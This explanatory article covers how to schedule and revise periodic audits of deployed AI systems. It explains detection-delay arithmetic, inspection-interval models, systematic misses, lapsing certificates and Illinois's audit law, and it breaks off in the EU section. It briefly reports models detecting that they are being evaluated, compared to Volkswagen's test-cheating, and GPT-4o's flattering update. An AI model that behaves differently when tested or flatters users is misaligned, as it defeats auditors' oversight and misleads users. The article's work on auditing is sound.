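# Scheduling and Revising Periodic Audits of Deployed AI Systems After Missed Failures

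## What a periodic audit of a deployed AI system is, and how it misses failures

A periodic audit of a deployed AI system is a planned examination, repeated at regular intervals, of whether a system already in use, or the organization that runs it, meets stated criteria. The developer's own staff or an independent auditor may carry it out. Each audit contains one or more checks, which are individual tests such as a set of questions with known answers or a search through stored conversations. If a chatbot has started to give dangerous medical advice, or a hiring program has started to reject qualified applicants, one of the checks should detect the problem so that it can be fixed. Sometimes, however, the system is failing and none of the checks detect it.

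Whether an audit has missed a failure depends on the criteria. COMPAS is a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants because its false positives (people marked as likely reoffenders who did not reoffend) were unevenly distributed across races. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated the same likelihood of reoffending regardless of race. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that both sides used the same data. An auditor who tested only calibration would have passed COMPAS, but by ProPublica's criterion the audit would have missed a failure.

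### Audits, release tests and monitoring

Developers test their systems before release, mostly under controlled conditions. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why these tests are not enough. Controlled tests leave out much of what happens in real use, and the same input can produce different outputs at different times, so a good answer in a test does not guarantee a good answer later.

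Continuous monitoring, like an audit, takes place after release, but it runs all the time. Software scores live conversations or tracks error rates and sends an alert when a value passes a set threshold. Monitoring is fast but limited to signals that somebody thought to automate. An audit happens less often but can go deeper, for example by interviewing staff or having a person read a few hundred transcripts in full.

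The term "monitoring" has no settled meaning. Rao and colleagues use it for any measurement after release, which would include audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves "continuous monitoring" for ongoing checks for changes that might invalidate an earlier audit. It recommends deep audits for things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and automated monitoring for things that can change overnight.

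Automated monitors do not make audits redundant. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services, which found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. That figure can only include incidents that someone noticed, so automated monitors probably miss a larger share.

### What can change while the name stays the same

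An auditor who returns after six months may find that a product has changed substantially under the same name, most obviously in the model it uses. Developers often sell access under an alias, a stable label that points to whichever version they currently recommend. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, traced one such alias, deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It stayed available while the company changed the model behind it across ten documented releases in nineteen months. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of the model's launch, all under the same name.

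A developer can change the software around a model without changing the model itself. This software includes the system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation), the filters on inputs and outputs, the sources the system searches, the tools it may use, and the rules that route a question to one model or another. Brundage and colleagues warn that a looser filter or a new tool can materially change the risk even when the model is identical.

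The hardware and settings used to run a model also matter. A hosting company can save memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely (quantization), which can affect the answers. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Together AI disclosed that it served one of OpenAI's open models in a format called MXFP4, while its competitor Groq did not disclose the precision it used for the same model.

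The way people use a system can also change without any action by the developer. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Test questions from that earlier period would have covered little of this use. Finally, the organization can reassign the people who handle incidents or relax its release conditions without changing the product's name.

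*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives a rough count of how often systems change quietly. For more than four months, its researchers sent hourly requests to 189 access points at ten providers and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its possible next words. A shift in those probabilities suggests that something behind the access point has changed. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 access points, so about 15% of the sample changed at least once, if the suspicions are right. Two of the providers declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, where users might have expected more stability.

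This is especially awkward for independent auditors. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, and found that none lets outsiders confirm that the model they are querying is the one in the published safety evaluation. Anthropic came closest, by naming a fixed version in its evaluation. Such confirmation seems technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate already labels each version with a cryptographic fingerprint. Six of the nine companies also have terms of service that forbid outside benchmarking or could plausibly be read to forbid it. So an outside auditor who passes a system in March often cannot show that the result still applies in April. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

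### The basic terms

Checking a fridge in a school kitchen has most of the same problems as periodically auditing a deployed AI system. The cook must keep the fridge below 5 °C and reads its thermometer every Monday morning.

| Term | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The probability that a check flags a failure that is present | How often the Monday reading is high when the fridge really is too warm |
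| False alarm | A flag from a check when no failure is present | A high reading because the door has just stood open for a delivery, though the food is still cold |
| Audit interval | The time between two scheduled runs of the same audit | One week |
| Trigger | An event, such as a model update or an incident, that calls for an audit before the next scheduled one | A power cut on Thursday |
| Detection delay | The time from the start of a failure to its discovery | The compressor dies on Wednesday and the cook finds out on Monday: five days |
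| Known positive | A case in which the auditor knows the failure is present, and can test whether the check finds it | A fridge that the cook unplugged overnight on purpose |
| Look-back review | A re-examination of past records or past versions after a missed failure comes to light | Rereading the temperature log after the fault turns up |
| Re-specification | A change to what an audit examines, how it measures, or what counts as a pass | Moving the thermometer from the back wall to the door shelf |

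A check's sensitivity is always relative to a particular failure. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), for instance, treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that the model's parameters are the same as before or that they differ. A false positive means reporting a change that did not occur, and a false negative means missing a real one. Such a detector could detect parameter changes very accurately and still be nearly useless for finding harmful behavior, because many changes are harmless and an unchanged model can start to fail when its users change.

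An auditor can usually raise sensitivity by flagging weaker signals, but this also produces more false alarms, and somebody has to look into each one.

An auditor who relies on triggers needs a way to learn that one has occurred. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger: a marked shift in capabilities or refusals, a drift in the answers to a fixed set of prompts, and any change to a component such as the system prompt or a filter. The first two can be detected only if someone is already measuring between audits. A developer can log its component changes, but outsiders generally cannot see them.

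### Two ways to miss a failure

A failure can begin and do its harm between two audits. OpenAI began releasing an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and had started to withdraw it by April 28; the withdrawal took about a day. A quarterly audit would very likely have fallen outside that window. More frequent audits help with failures like this because they shorten the expected delay before detection. An audit triggered by the update would have helped more, because the failure arrived with the update and OpenAI knew its date in advance.

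The other possibility is that the audit runs while the failure is present and passes the system anyway. The remedy then depends on why the audit missed the failure.

A random miss is due to chance, and repeating the same check can correct it. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one in fifty questions of a certain kind, and auditors ask it twenty of them. About two times in three, all twenty answers will be harmless. Repeating the check next month with twenty new questions may catch the problem, and a larger sample would be more likely to catch it.

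A systematic miss comes from the design of the check, so repeating the check cannot correct it. If a fridge thermometer hangs against the cooling element, it may show 4 °C while the milk in the door is at 9 °C. Reading it daily instead of weekly only produces more wrong readings.

Auditors can easily turn a random miss into a systematic one by reusing the same questions, which they like to do so that they can compare this quarter's score with the last. If chance left the revealing question out of the original set, every later run will omit it too. Even if the auditor reruns the set weekly, only the system's answers can vary from run to run.

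### Where systematic misses come from

Systematic misses have five main sources:

- The audit examines the wrong population, as when auditors test a company's best-known chatbot and the failure sits in a version for one large customer; Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness".
- The check measures the wrong quantity: OpenAI's trial of the April 2025 update recorded whether users liked the model, and the fault was that the model flattered them.
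- An average dilutes the effect, because a failure in one kind of use barely moves a figure for all uses together.
- Test conditions differ from real use, for example when the auditor tests a trial copy whose filters and prompts do not match the live product.
- No check for the failure exists at all, which was true of flattery in OpenAI's release process, although the company's own published principles for its models explicitly discouraged it.

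The same incident can belong under more than one of these, as OpenAI's does.

An overall error rate can hide a large increase in errors on one topic, because conversations on other topics dilute it. Suppose 2% of conversations are about medication doses, and the error rate in those conversations jumps from 5% to 25%. The overall error rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points, which in most months would be mistaken for noise. Vadlamani and colleagues raise a similar concern about scoring a general-purpose model for toxicity across all tasks at once, since tasks such as writing lesson plans and writing code have little in common.

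Auditors often measure the wrong quantity, such as approval ratings or usage figures, because it is already available and the right one is not. Checking whether a system's answers were correct requires knowing the correct answers, and Rao and colleagues report that for live systems these tend to come late, cost a lot or never arrive. Participants in the workshops behind their review mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where it is easiest to look.

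A system can also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognized the official emissions test and cut emissions while it lasted, a case that Vadlamani and colleagues cite as a warning about benchmarks. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI model could do something similar without anyone having planned it. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. If they do, repeating a test they recognize will not reveal the difference.

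### What a clean result is worth

A clean result is evidence of safety only as far as the check could have come out otherwise. Let *p* be the auditor's estimate, before the check, of the probability that the failure is present, *s* the sensitivity of the check, and *f* the probability of a false alarm when the failure is absent. After a clean result, the probability that the failure is present is

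*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose the chance of failure is 20% before a check that has a 5% false-alarm probability. If the check has a sensitivity of 90%, a clean result lowers the chance of failure to about 2.6%. If the design hides the failure completely, the check flags failing and healthy systems at the same 5% rate, so the chance of failure after a clean result is still 20%.

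Repeating the two checks widens the difference between them. The twenty-question check has a sensitivity of only about a third, but its misses are random if each run uses new questions. Twelve clean monthly runs would therefore reduce the chance that a failure had been present all year to below half a percent, whereas twelve clean runs of the check that cannot detect the hidden failure would leave that chance at 20%.

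## How interval and sensitivity determine the time to detection

A failure can do harm until someone finds it, so it makes sense to compare audit schedules by their expected detection delay. This delay depends on the audit interval, the audit's sensitivity, and whether each audit has a fresh chance of finding a failure that the previous one missed.

### The expected delay

Suppose an auditor runs the same audit every *T* days and a failure begins at a random moment between two runs. If the audit always found the failure, the average time to detection would be *T*/2 days, which is the average wait until the next run.

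With a sensitivity *s* below 1, the auditor may need several runs. If every run has the same chance *s* of finding the failure, whatever happened at earlier runs, it takes 1/*s* runs on average, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. The first run comes after *T*/2 days and each of the other 1/*s* − 1 runs adds *T* days, so the expected delay is

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*s* − 1) = *T*(1/*s* − 1/2).

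The table gives the expected delay in days for some typical values.

| Sensitivity | Audit every 90 days | Audit every 45 days | Audit every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 23 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 28 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 135 | 68 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 405 | 203 | 32 |

On average, quarterly audits with a sensitivity of 0.9 detect a failure only ten days later than perfect ones would. At a sensitivity of 0.2, the expected delay is over a year, and halving the interval still leaves about 203 days. Some failures last much longer than these averages. At a sensitivity of 0.2, a failure has a 41% chance of going undetected through four quarterly audits in a row and an 11% chance of going undetected through ten.

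If an auditor can either double the sensitivity or halve the interval, doubling the sensitivity always gives the shorter average delay, by *T*/4. In the quarterly example, raising *s* from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the average delay to 180 days. But frequent checks can make up for low sensitivity, as the bottom right corner of the table shows. A weekly check that misses four failures in five finds them sooner, on average, than a quarterly audit that misses one in ten. By this calculation, cheap automated checks can be very useful, provided their misses are independent.

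### The interval that costs least

More audits cost more money, but failures also cost more the longer they go undetected. Reliability engineers worked out this trade-off decades ago for equipment that can break without anyone noticing, such as standby generators and stored missiles. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, call the model by Barlow, Hunter and Proschan the most famous of its kind. In that model, the owner pays a fixed amount for each inspection and a further amount for each unit of time a failure goes undetected, and picks the inspection times that minimize the expected total cost.

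The calculation is short if the intervals are equal and failures arrive at a constant rate. Let *c* be the cost of an audit, λ the number of failures a year, *d* the cost of leaving one failure undetected for a year, and *T* the interval in years. The audits cost *c*/*T* a year. The failures cost λ*d* times the expected delay, so the yearly total is

*c*/*T* + λ*dT*(1/*s* − 1/2).

As *T* grows, the cost of audits falls and the cost of failures rises. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens at

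*T* = √( *c* / (λ*d*(1/*s* − 1/2)) ).

Barlow, Hunter and Proschan assumed perfect inspections (*s* = 1), which gives √(2*c*/(λ*d*)). This formula also appears in *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, and has the same form as a classic formula for how often a business should reorder stock. Kaio and Osaki extended the model to inspections that can miss a failure, and their result contains the same factor 1/*s* − 1/2, written in terms of the probability of a miss.

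If an audit costs $10,000, failures occur twice a year, and each undetected failure costs $1,000 a day, an audit that catches every failure should run about every 60 days. If the sensitivity is 0.5, the best interval is about 35 days. Even with these more frequent audits, the expected delay before detection rises from 30 days to 52, and the yearly cost of audits and failures combined rises from about $121,000 to $209,000. Making the audit perfect would therefore be worth up to about $88,000 a year.

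In practice λ and *d* are guesses, but the square root in the formula reduces the effect of errors in them. If the auditor estimates the failure rate at four times its true value, the interval is half its proper length, and the total cost is only 25% above the minimum. More elaborate scheduling also saves little. Kaio and Osaki compared the exact optimum with three approximate methods for a system more likely to fail as it ages, and the worst of the three raised the cost by less than half a percent.

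Failures in AI systems often arrive with updates, so a constant failure rate describes them poorly. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (Keller, 1974) lets the frequency of checks vary over time. When the loss is proportional to the delay in detection, the best frequency is proportional to the square root of the failure rate. So if failures are nine times as likely in the month after an update, the auditor should audit three times as often that month.

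False alarms raise the cost of an audit. If the auditor investigates each flag before anyone acts on it, the expected cost of those investigations is included in *c*. The consequences can be worse when every flag leads straight to a repair. In *Imperfect inspection and replacement of a system with a defective state*, Berrade, Scarf and colleagues modeled a component that is replaced after every positive inspection, right or wrong. Some replacements are weak, for instance because they were installed badly. More inspections then lead to more needless replacements and more weak parts, which can make the system less reliable. A developer who rolled back or patched a model at every flag would run a similar risk, since a hurried change to a healthy model can introduce a fault.

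The formula also assumes that only an audit can end a failure. As *s* approaches zero, the recommended interval shrinks toward zero and the cost grows without limit, which is absurd advice for an audit that rarely detects a failure. Sometimes it is better not to audit at all, and *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections*, a letter in the journal *Operations Research*, gives a rule for deciding this, based on the penalty costs and the chance of detecting an existing failure.

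The numbers above give a simple version of such a rule. Suppose user complaints reveal a failure after 60 days on average, and a failure that has already lasted a month is no closer to discovery than a new one. With two failures a year, an average of 0.33 undetected failures are present at any time. An audit with sensitivity *s* finds an average of 0.33*s* failures and prevents 60 more days of harm from each, worth $60,000. It therefore saves about $20,000 × *s*, so an audit that costs $10,000 pays for itself only if *s* is above roughly one half.

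### When misses are not independent

Everything so far assumes that misses are random. If an audit with random misses finds half of all failures on its first run, a second run brings the total to 75% and a third to 88%. If the misses are systematic, the total stays at 50%, but the first run's results are the same in both cases.

Even a milder difference in how easy failures are to detect can make the estimate much too low. Suppose half of all failures have a 90% chance of detection at each run and the other half have a 10% chance. The average sensitivity is 0.5, for which the formula gives a delay of 135 days with quarterly audits. The true average is about 455 days, because the failures that are hard to detect go unnoticed for so long. An auditor who knows only the average sensitivity will therefore tend to underestimate the delay.

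Engineers who test safety equipment have a formula for the extreme case, in which the test cannot reveal some faults at all. For example, a valve that must close in an emergency normally stays open, so nobody notices if it is stuck. At regular intervals, the operator runs a proof test to check whether the valve would work. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing* divides the possible faults into those the test can reveal and those it cannot. The second kind may remain for the whole life of the equipment, unless an emergency exposes them or an overhaul renews everything.

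Let *C* be the share of faults that the test can reveal, λ the number of faults a year, *T* the interval between tests and *L* the life of the equipment. Faults of the kind that the test can reveal remain hidden for *T*/2 on average, and the others for about *L*/2. For rare faults, the average unavailability (the share of time during which the equipment would not work if needed) is then about

*C*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *C*)λ*L*/2.

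Rausand and Lundteigen give this formula with the interval between overhauls in place of *L*. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control equipment, uses the equipment's life.

Suppose there are 0.02 faults a year, the operator tests once a year, the equipment lasts ten years, and the test can reveal 90% of faults. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Average unavailability |
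|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Test twice a year | 0.0145 |
| Overhaul the equipment once, after five years | 0.014 |
| Improve the test so that it can reveal 99% of faults | 0.0109 |

The 10% of faults that the original test cannot reveal contribute 0.01, more than half of the total, and changing the interval cannot reduce that part. The operator would have to run the original test ten times a year to reduce the total to 0.0109. A single overhaul reduces the total slightly more than ten extra tests spread over the ten years. According to the trade article *Safety* (2025), the interval "doesn't matter much if the testing isn't catching what matters".

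Rausand and Lundteigen point out that engineers read the claim that a test "catches 90%" either as the share of faults that the test can reveal or as the chance that it detects a given fault. If every fault has a 90% chance of detection at each test, the delay formula gives an unavailability of 0.0122 instead of 0.019, and testing twice as often would halve it. Rausand and Lundteigen mention that the chance may vary from fault to fault but set the issue aside. An AI auditor can't do the same, because the choice between a shorter interval and a different check depends on whether the chance varies.

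For an AI system, *L* corresponds to the time until something other than the standard check would reveal the failure, such as a complaint, a lawsuit or a different kind of audit. *L* may be much shorter than the product's life when the failure annoys users, and very long when it pleases them or affects people who never see the system.

Narrow checks can still be valuable in combination with broader ones. Closing a valve completely often means shutting down the plant, so some operators regularly move it slightly to find out whether it is stuck. In Rausand and Lundteigen's example, this partial test can reveal 80% of faults and is done every two months, with a full test once a year. By the simple formula, adding the partial tests cuts the average unavailability by two thirds. An operator can also use the partial tests as a reason to do full tests less often, which saves money but loses some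 or all of the safety gain. An AI developer who adds automated monitoring and then cancels the deep audits makes the same trade, possibly without noticing.

### How sampling affects sensitivity

Many checks work by sampling. The auditor reads some transcripts, or examines some decisions, and looks for faulty ones. Let *p* be the share of items that are faulty, *n* the number of items that the auditor draws at random, and *s* the probability that the auditor recognizes a faulty item. The chance of drawing a faulty item and recognizing it is *ps* each time, so the probability of finding at least one is

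1 − (1 − *ps*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The sensitivity of the whole check is the probability that the reader recognizes at least one fault in the sample. If 1% of transcripts are faulty and the reader recognizes every fault, reading 300 transcripts gives a sensitivity of 95%. If the reader recognizes only half of the faults, the sensitivity falls to 78%.

With that reader, a quarterly sample of 300 transcripts gives an expected delay of 71 days. Splitting the sample into monthly batches of 100 lowers the delay to 61 days, and reading the transcripts one at a time, evenly spread over the quarter, lowers it to 60. Auditing more often therefore helps very little unless the auditor also reads more transcripts or gets better at recognizing faults.

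When the auditor finds nothing, the same formula gives an upper limit on how common the fault can be. If *ps* were above about 3/*n*, the chance of finding nothing would be less than 5%, so *p* is at most about 3/(*ns*) with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three and usually state it for *s* = 1.

If a reader who recognizes every fault finds none in 300 transcripts, they can conclude that at most about 1% of conversations are faulty. That upper bound rises to about 2% if the reader recognizes half of the faults, and to about 10% if they recognize a tenth. On a service with a million conversations a day, even 1% would mean 10,000 faulty ones. To calculate the bound, the auditor needs an estimate of *s*, the share of faults the reader recognizes, which they can get, for example, by mixing transcripts with known faults into the sample.

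### How many audits to run

The same arithmetic applies when auditors sample people's work instead of transcripts. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) worry that researchers at AI companies no longer understand the code and experiments that AI produces for them. They propose that auditors pick a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and question the people responsible, who must answer without AI assistance. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work.

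Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many of these audits it takes to find at least one failure. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 audits find a failure with 99% probability, and they consider 17 a modest quarterly budget. They assume random selection and independent failures, and do not account for audits that pass work they should fail. The last two columns below include such misses, with a sensitivity of 0.5 for each audit.

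| Share of work that would fail | Audits for 99% detection, as published | Detection with that number if *s* = 0.5 | Audits for 99% detection if *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 90% | 182 |
| 10% | 44 | 90% | 90 |
| 25% | 17 | 90% | 35 |

A sensitivity of 0.5 is only an illustration, but audits seem likely to miss some failures. For example, people could study the code just before the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this with short notice and unplanned follow-up questions. No company has tried the method yet, so nobody knows how well these measures work.

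If the misses are independent, the drop in sensitivity from 99% to 90% adds little delay. With quarterly rounds, the expected time to find at least one failure rises from 46 days to about 55. How auditors choose the work they check could matter more. Suppose a quarter of the teams produce only failing work and the other teams produce none. Seventeen pieces of work drawn at random from the whole company would reveal at least one failure 99% of the time. If the auditors saved effort by drawing all seventeen from three randomly chosen teams, they would have about a 42% chance of missing every failing team.

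When failures are rare, random selection takes many audits to find one. Bodkin and colleagues suggest also using warning signs, such as a lack of human review, to choose what to audit. If the warning signs raised the failure rate in the selected work from 5% to 15%, 29 audits would be enough instead of 90. But the results would no longer show how common failures are across the company, so Bodkin and colleagues want reports to separate these audits from those that sample the whole company.

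### Detecting a small drop in an average

Some failures do not produce items that are plainly faulty. A model may just answer slightly fewer questions correctly than before, and the auditor has to distinguish the drop from chance variation between two samples. For a check with a 5% false-alarm probability and a sensitivity of 80%, the number of questions needed in each sample is approximately

*n* = 16*v*/δ²,

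where δ is the size of the drop and *v* is the variance of a single score. For answers that are either right or wrong, *v* = *q*(1 − *q*), with *q* the usual share of correct answers. The 16 is a rounded value of 2(1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the false-alarm probability and 0.84 from the sensitivity.

If a model usually gets 80% of questions right, the auditor needs about 1,000 questions per run to detect a drop of five percentage points, 6,400 for two points and 26,000 for one point. Halving the size of the drop to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed. With only 1,000 questions per run, the sensitivity to a two-point drop is about 20%, the value at which the quarterly audit had an expected delay of 405 days.

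The required sample grows further when an audit averages over uses that the failure doesn't affect, a problem that comes up again with Claude's quality regressions of 2025 and 2026. In the earlier example, the error rate on medication doses rose from 5% to 25%, but the overall error rate rose by only 0.4 percentage points. If the overall rate had started at 5%, detecting that rise would take nearly 50,000 conversations per run. Around 50 per run would be enough if all of them were about medication doses.

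Reusing the same questions also reduces the sample size needed, because differences in difficulty between two sets of questions no longer add noise. Suppose that between two runs 4% of answers change from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, again a drop of two points. A fixed set of about 1,200 questions would be enough to detect this drop, instead of 6,400 new ones each time. But the auditor learns nothing about problems outside the set, so it seems sensible to keep a fixed core and add new questions at every run.

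The choice of baseline can also turn a random miss into a systematic one. An auditor who compares each quarter only with the previous one has a single chance to find a sudden drop. If random variation hides the drop in that comparison, every later comparison is between two equally bad quarters. The auditor should instead keep comparing against results from before the drop, and this baseline should be large because its sampling error affects every comparison.

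## Audit schedules in laws and in developers' policies

The formula for the cheapest audit interval requires a failure rate and a cost of harm, and lawmakers and developers can only guess at both. They have picked round numbers such as six months or a year, tied audits to events such as a new release, or asked for continuous measurement.

### Calendar, trigger or continuous measurement

An audit with a fixed date takes place even if nobody has noticed a reason for one. Staff who are busy with a launch can't put it off by arguing that nothing important has changed. The audit can also catch failures that began without any specific event, for example because people started using the product differently. Fixed dates are also the norm in internal auditing. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, report that internal auditors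 typically examine high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three years.

Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three releases would occur between annual audits. By the delay formula, annual audits that catch every failure take six months on average to find one, and those with a sensitivity of 0.5 take eighteen months.

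Quarterly audits would cut those delays by three quarters, but they are rare even in high-risk industries. A formal internal audit often takes several weeks and occupies engineers and safety staff as well as auditors. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend a quarterly or half-yearly cycle only for the fastest-moving areas, or for a while after an incident, to confirm that a repair lasts over several rounds. These follow-up audits can confirm the repair only if they could have found the original failure.

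Auditors also have to decide how often to revise their plan of what to examine. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, requires a new risk assessment for the plan at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a review every quarter. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the need for frequent reviews with Anthropic's reports on cyberattacks that used its models. In August 2025 the company described people closely directing the attacks, and by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Auditors who kept to a plan from August could have spent the autumn examining defenses against the older kind of attack. For systematic misses, reviewing the plan probably matters more than the audit interval, because it lets auditors add a check that doesn't exist yet.

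With triggers, audits happen when failures are most likely to start, such as just after an update. For events nobody planned for, Gomez and colleagues suggest rapid assurance reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give less certainty than a full audit.

A trigger works only if somebody recognizes it. If the trigger is a test result, such as a jump in a benchmark score, the overall sensitivity is the test's sensitivity multiplied by the audit's. For example, if the trigger catches 70% of the changes that introduce a failure, and the audit finds 90% of the failures it looks for, together they find 63%. Some failures have no triggering event, because the data a system receives can also change after release, as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) notes.

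Continuous measurement has the shortest delay of the three. It can also be easier on staff, since software collects the logs that auditors would otherwise request. But it requires a large upfront investment, skills that many internal audit teams lack, and secure handling of a lot of sensitive data. Gomez and colleagues also warn of an "infinite regress", because the automated audit tools need oversight too. A monitor that never sends an alert looks the same whether the system is healthy or the monitor is broken, so someone has to test it regularly with cases that should trigger an alert.

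### Matching the audit to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues propose using all three methods, choosing among them by how quickly the thing being audited changes. Governance, safety culture, the conditions for releasing a model, incident response and security change slowly, so auditors would examine them in depth once or twice a year.

Training runs, model releases, later rounds of training and incidents are discrete events, and each could trigger a review of whether the developer put its safeguards in place and made appropriate decisions about risk. The live system's behavior, its configuration and its users' habits can change overnight, so Brundage and colleagues want software to log changes continuously and send an alert when the system departs from what the auditors certified. A lead auditor would combine the findings.

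Brundage and colleagues add that the schedule should take into account the effect on risk, the remaining uncertainty and the level of confidence that the audit is meant to provide, as well as speed.

The ordering seems right. Gomez and colleagues reach nearly the same one by asking how fast each kind of finding goes out of date. Findings about a model's behavior go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing ways around its safeguards. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about who has the authority to stop a release last longest.

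But the rate of change only indicates how soon a correct finding will go out of date, and the finding may have been wrong from the start. Gomez and colleagues cite the large 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Investigators found that the company had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents, yet had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An auditor who read only those documents could have passed Equifax every year, or even every month. A search for unpatched software would have had a much better chance of finding the problem.

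The match also shouldn't be too literal, since by Keller's square-root rule the best audit frequency rises more slowly than the failure rate.

### Certificates that lapse

An audit often ends in a certificate or a published conclusion, and customers may rely on it long after the system has changed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state in each certificate the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model. Auditors would also state which changes are material, meaning large enough to require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors had reviewed the system. A simpler version gives the certificate a fixed expiry date.

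Other industries already have similar rules. Organizations with an information-security certificate must maintain their controls continuously and correct weaknesses when conditions change. An aviation organization must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change to an AI system. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large a discrepancy must be before it matters, but there is no accepted equivalent for changes in a model's capabilities. AI developers may also update their products far more often than companies in other regulated industries, sometimes with subtle or gradual effects.

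If the threshold for suspending a certificate after a change is too low, the certificate is rarely valid. DeepSeek's documented releases under the name deepseek-chat came roughly every two months. If each release had suspended a certificate, and each review had taken six to eight weeks, the product would have been certified for less than three weeks in every two months. Brundage and colleagues seem aware of this risk, since they warn auditors against over-reacting to changes.

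If the threshold is too high, small updates can add up to a large change without affecting the certificate. Auditors should compare each new version with the last one they fully examined, just as they should compare test scores with an older baseline.

Outside auditors often cannot see such changes for themselves. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about upcoming changes and to have automated monitoring.

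### Illinois: an independent audit every year

New York City already required annual bias audits of hiring software when Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits do not begin until January 1, 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden. Skadden expects the delay to help developers prepare.

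The audit requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* estimates that only a handful of companies meet these criteria today.

Each company must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and publish material updates within 30 days. An independent third party audits the company's compliance every year. The company publishes a redacted summary, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the audit report. The bill also sets rules for auditors' access and how long records must be kept, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

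The developer writes most of the criteria for its own audit. *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, by the law firm Hunton, says the framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new review. Illinois therefore lets each developer define a material change. An auditor could find that a company followed its framework fully and still miss a failure that the framework doesn't check for.

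TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected during the debate that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection has some merit, since Brundage and colleagues also find that there is no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria. Auditors could be less subjective by checking only whether the company completed the steps in its framework. Their conclusions would be more consistent, but they would learn less about whether the steps work.

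Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of the summaries by Skadden, Hunton and National Law Review mentions an early audit after such an incident. If the law doesn't require one, the independent auditor might not examine a February incident until the following year.

California and New York regulate the same developers but do not require independent compliance audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). WTOP News reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply, but Cooley, a law firm that compared the three laws, seems more reliable. California does, however, require developers to publish summaries of their own risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model.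 They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

### The European Union

The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models combine dates, triggers and continuous monitoring. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, quotes the Code's provisions on timing.

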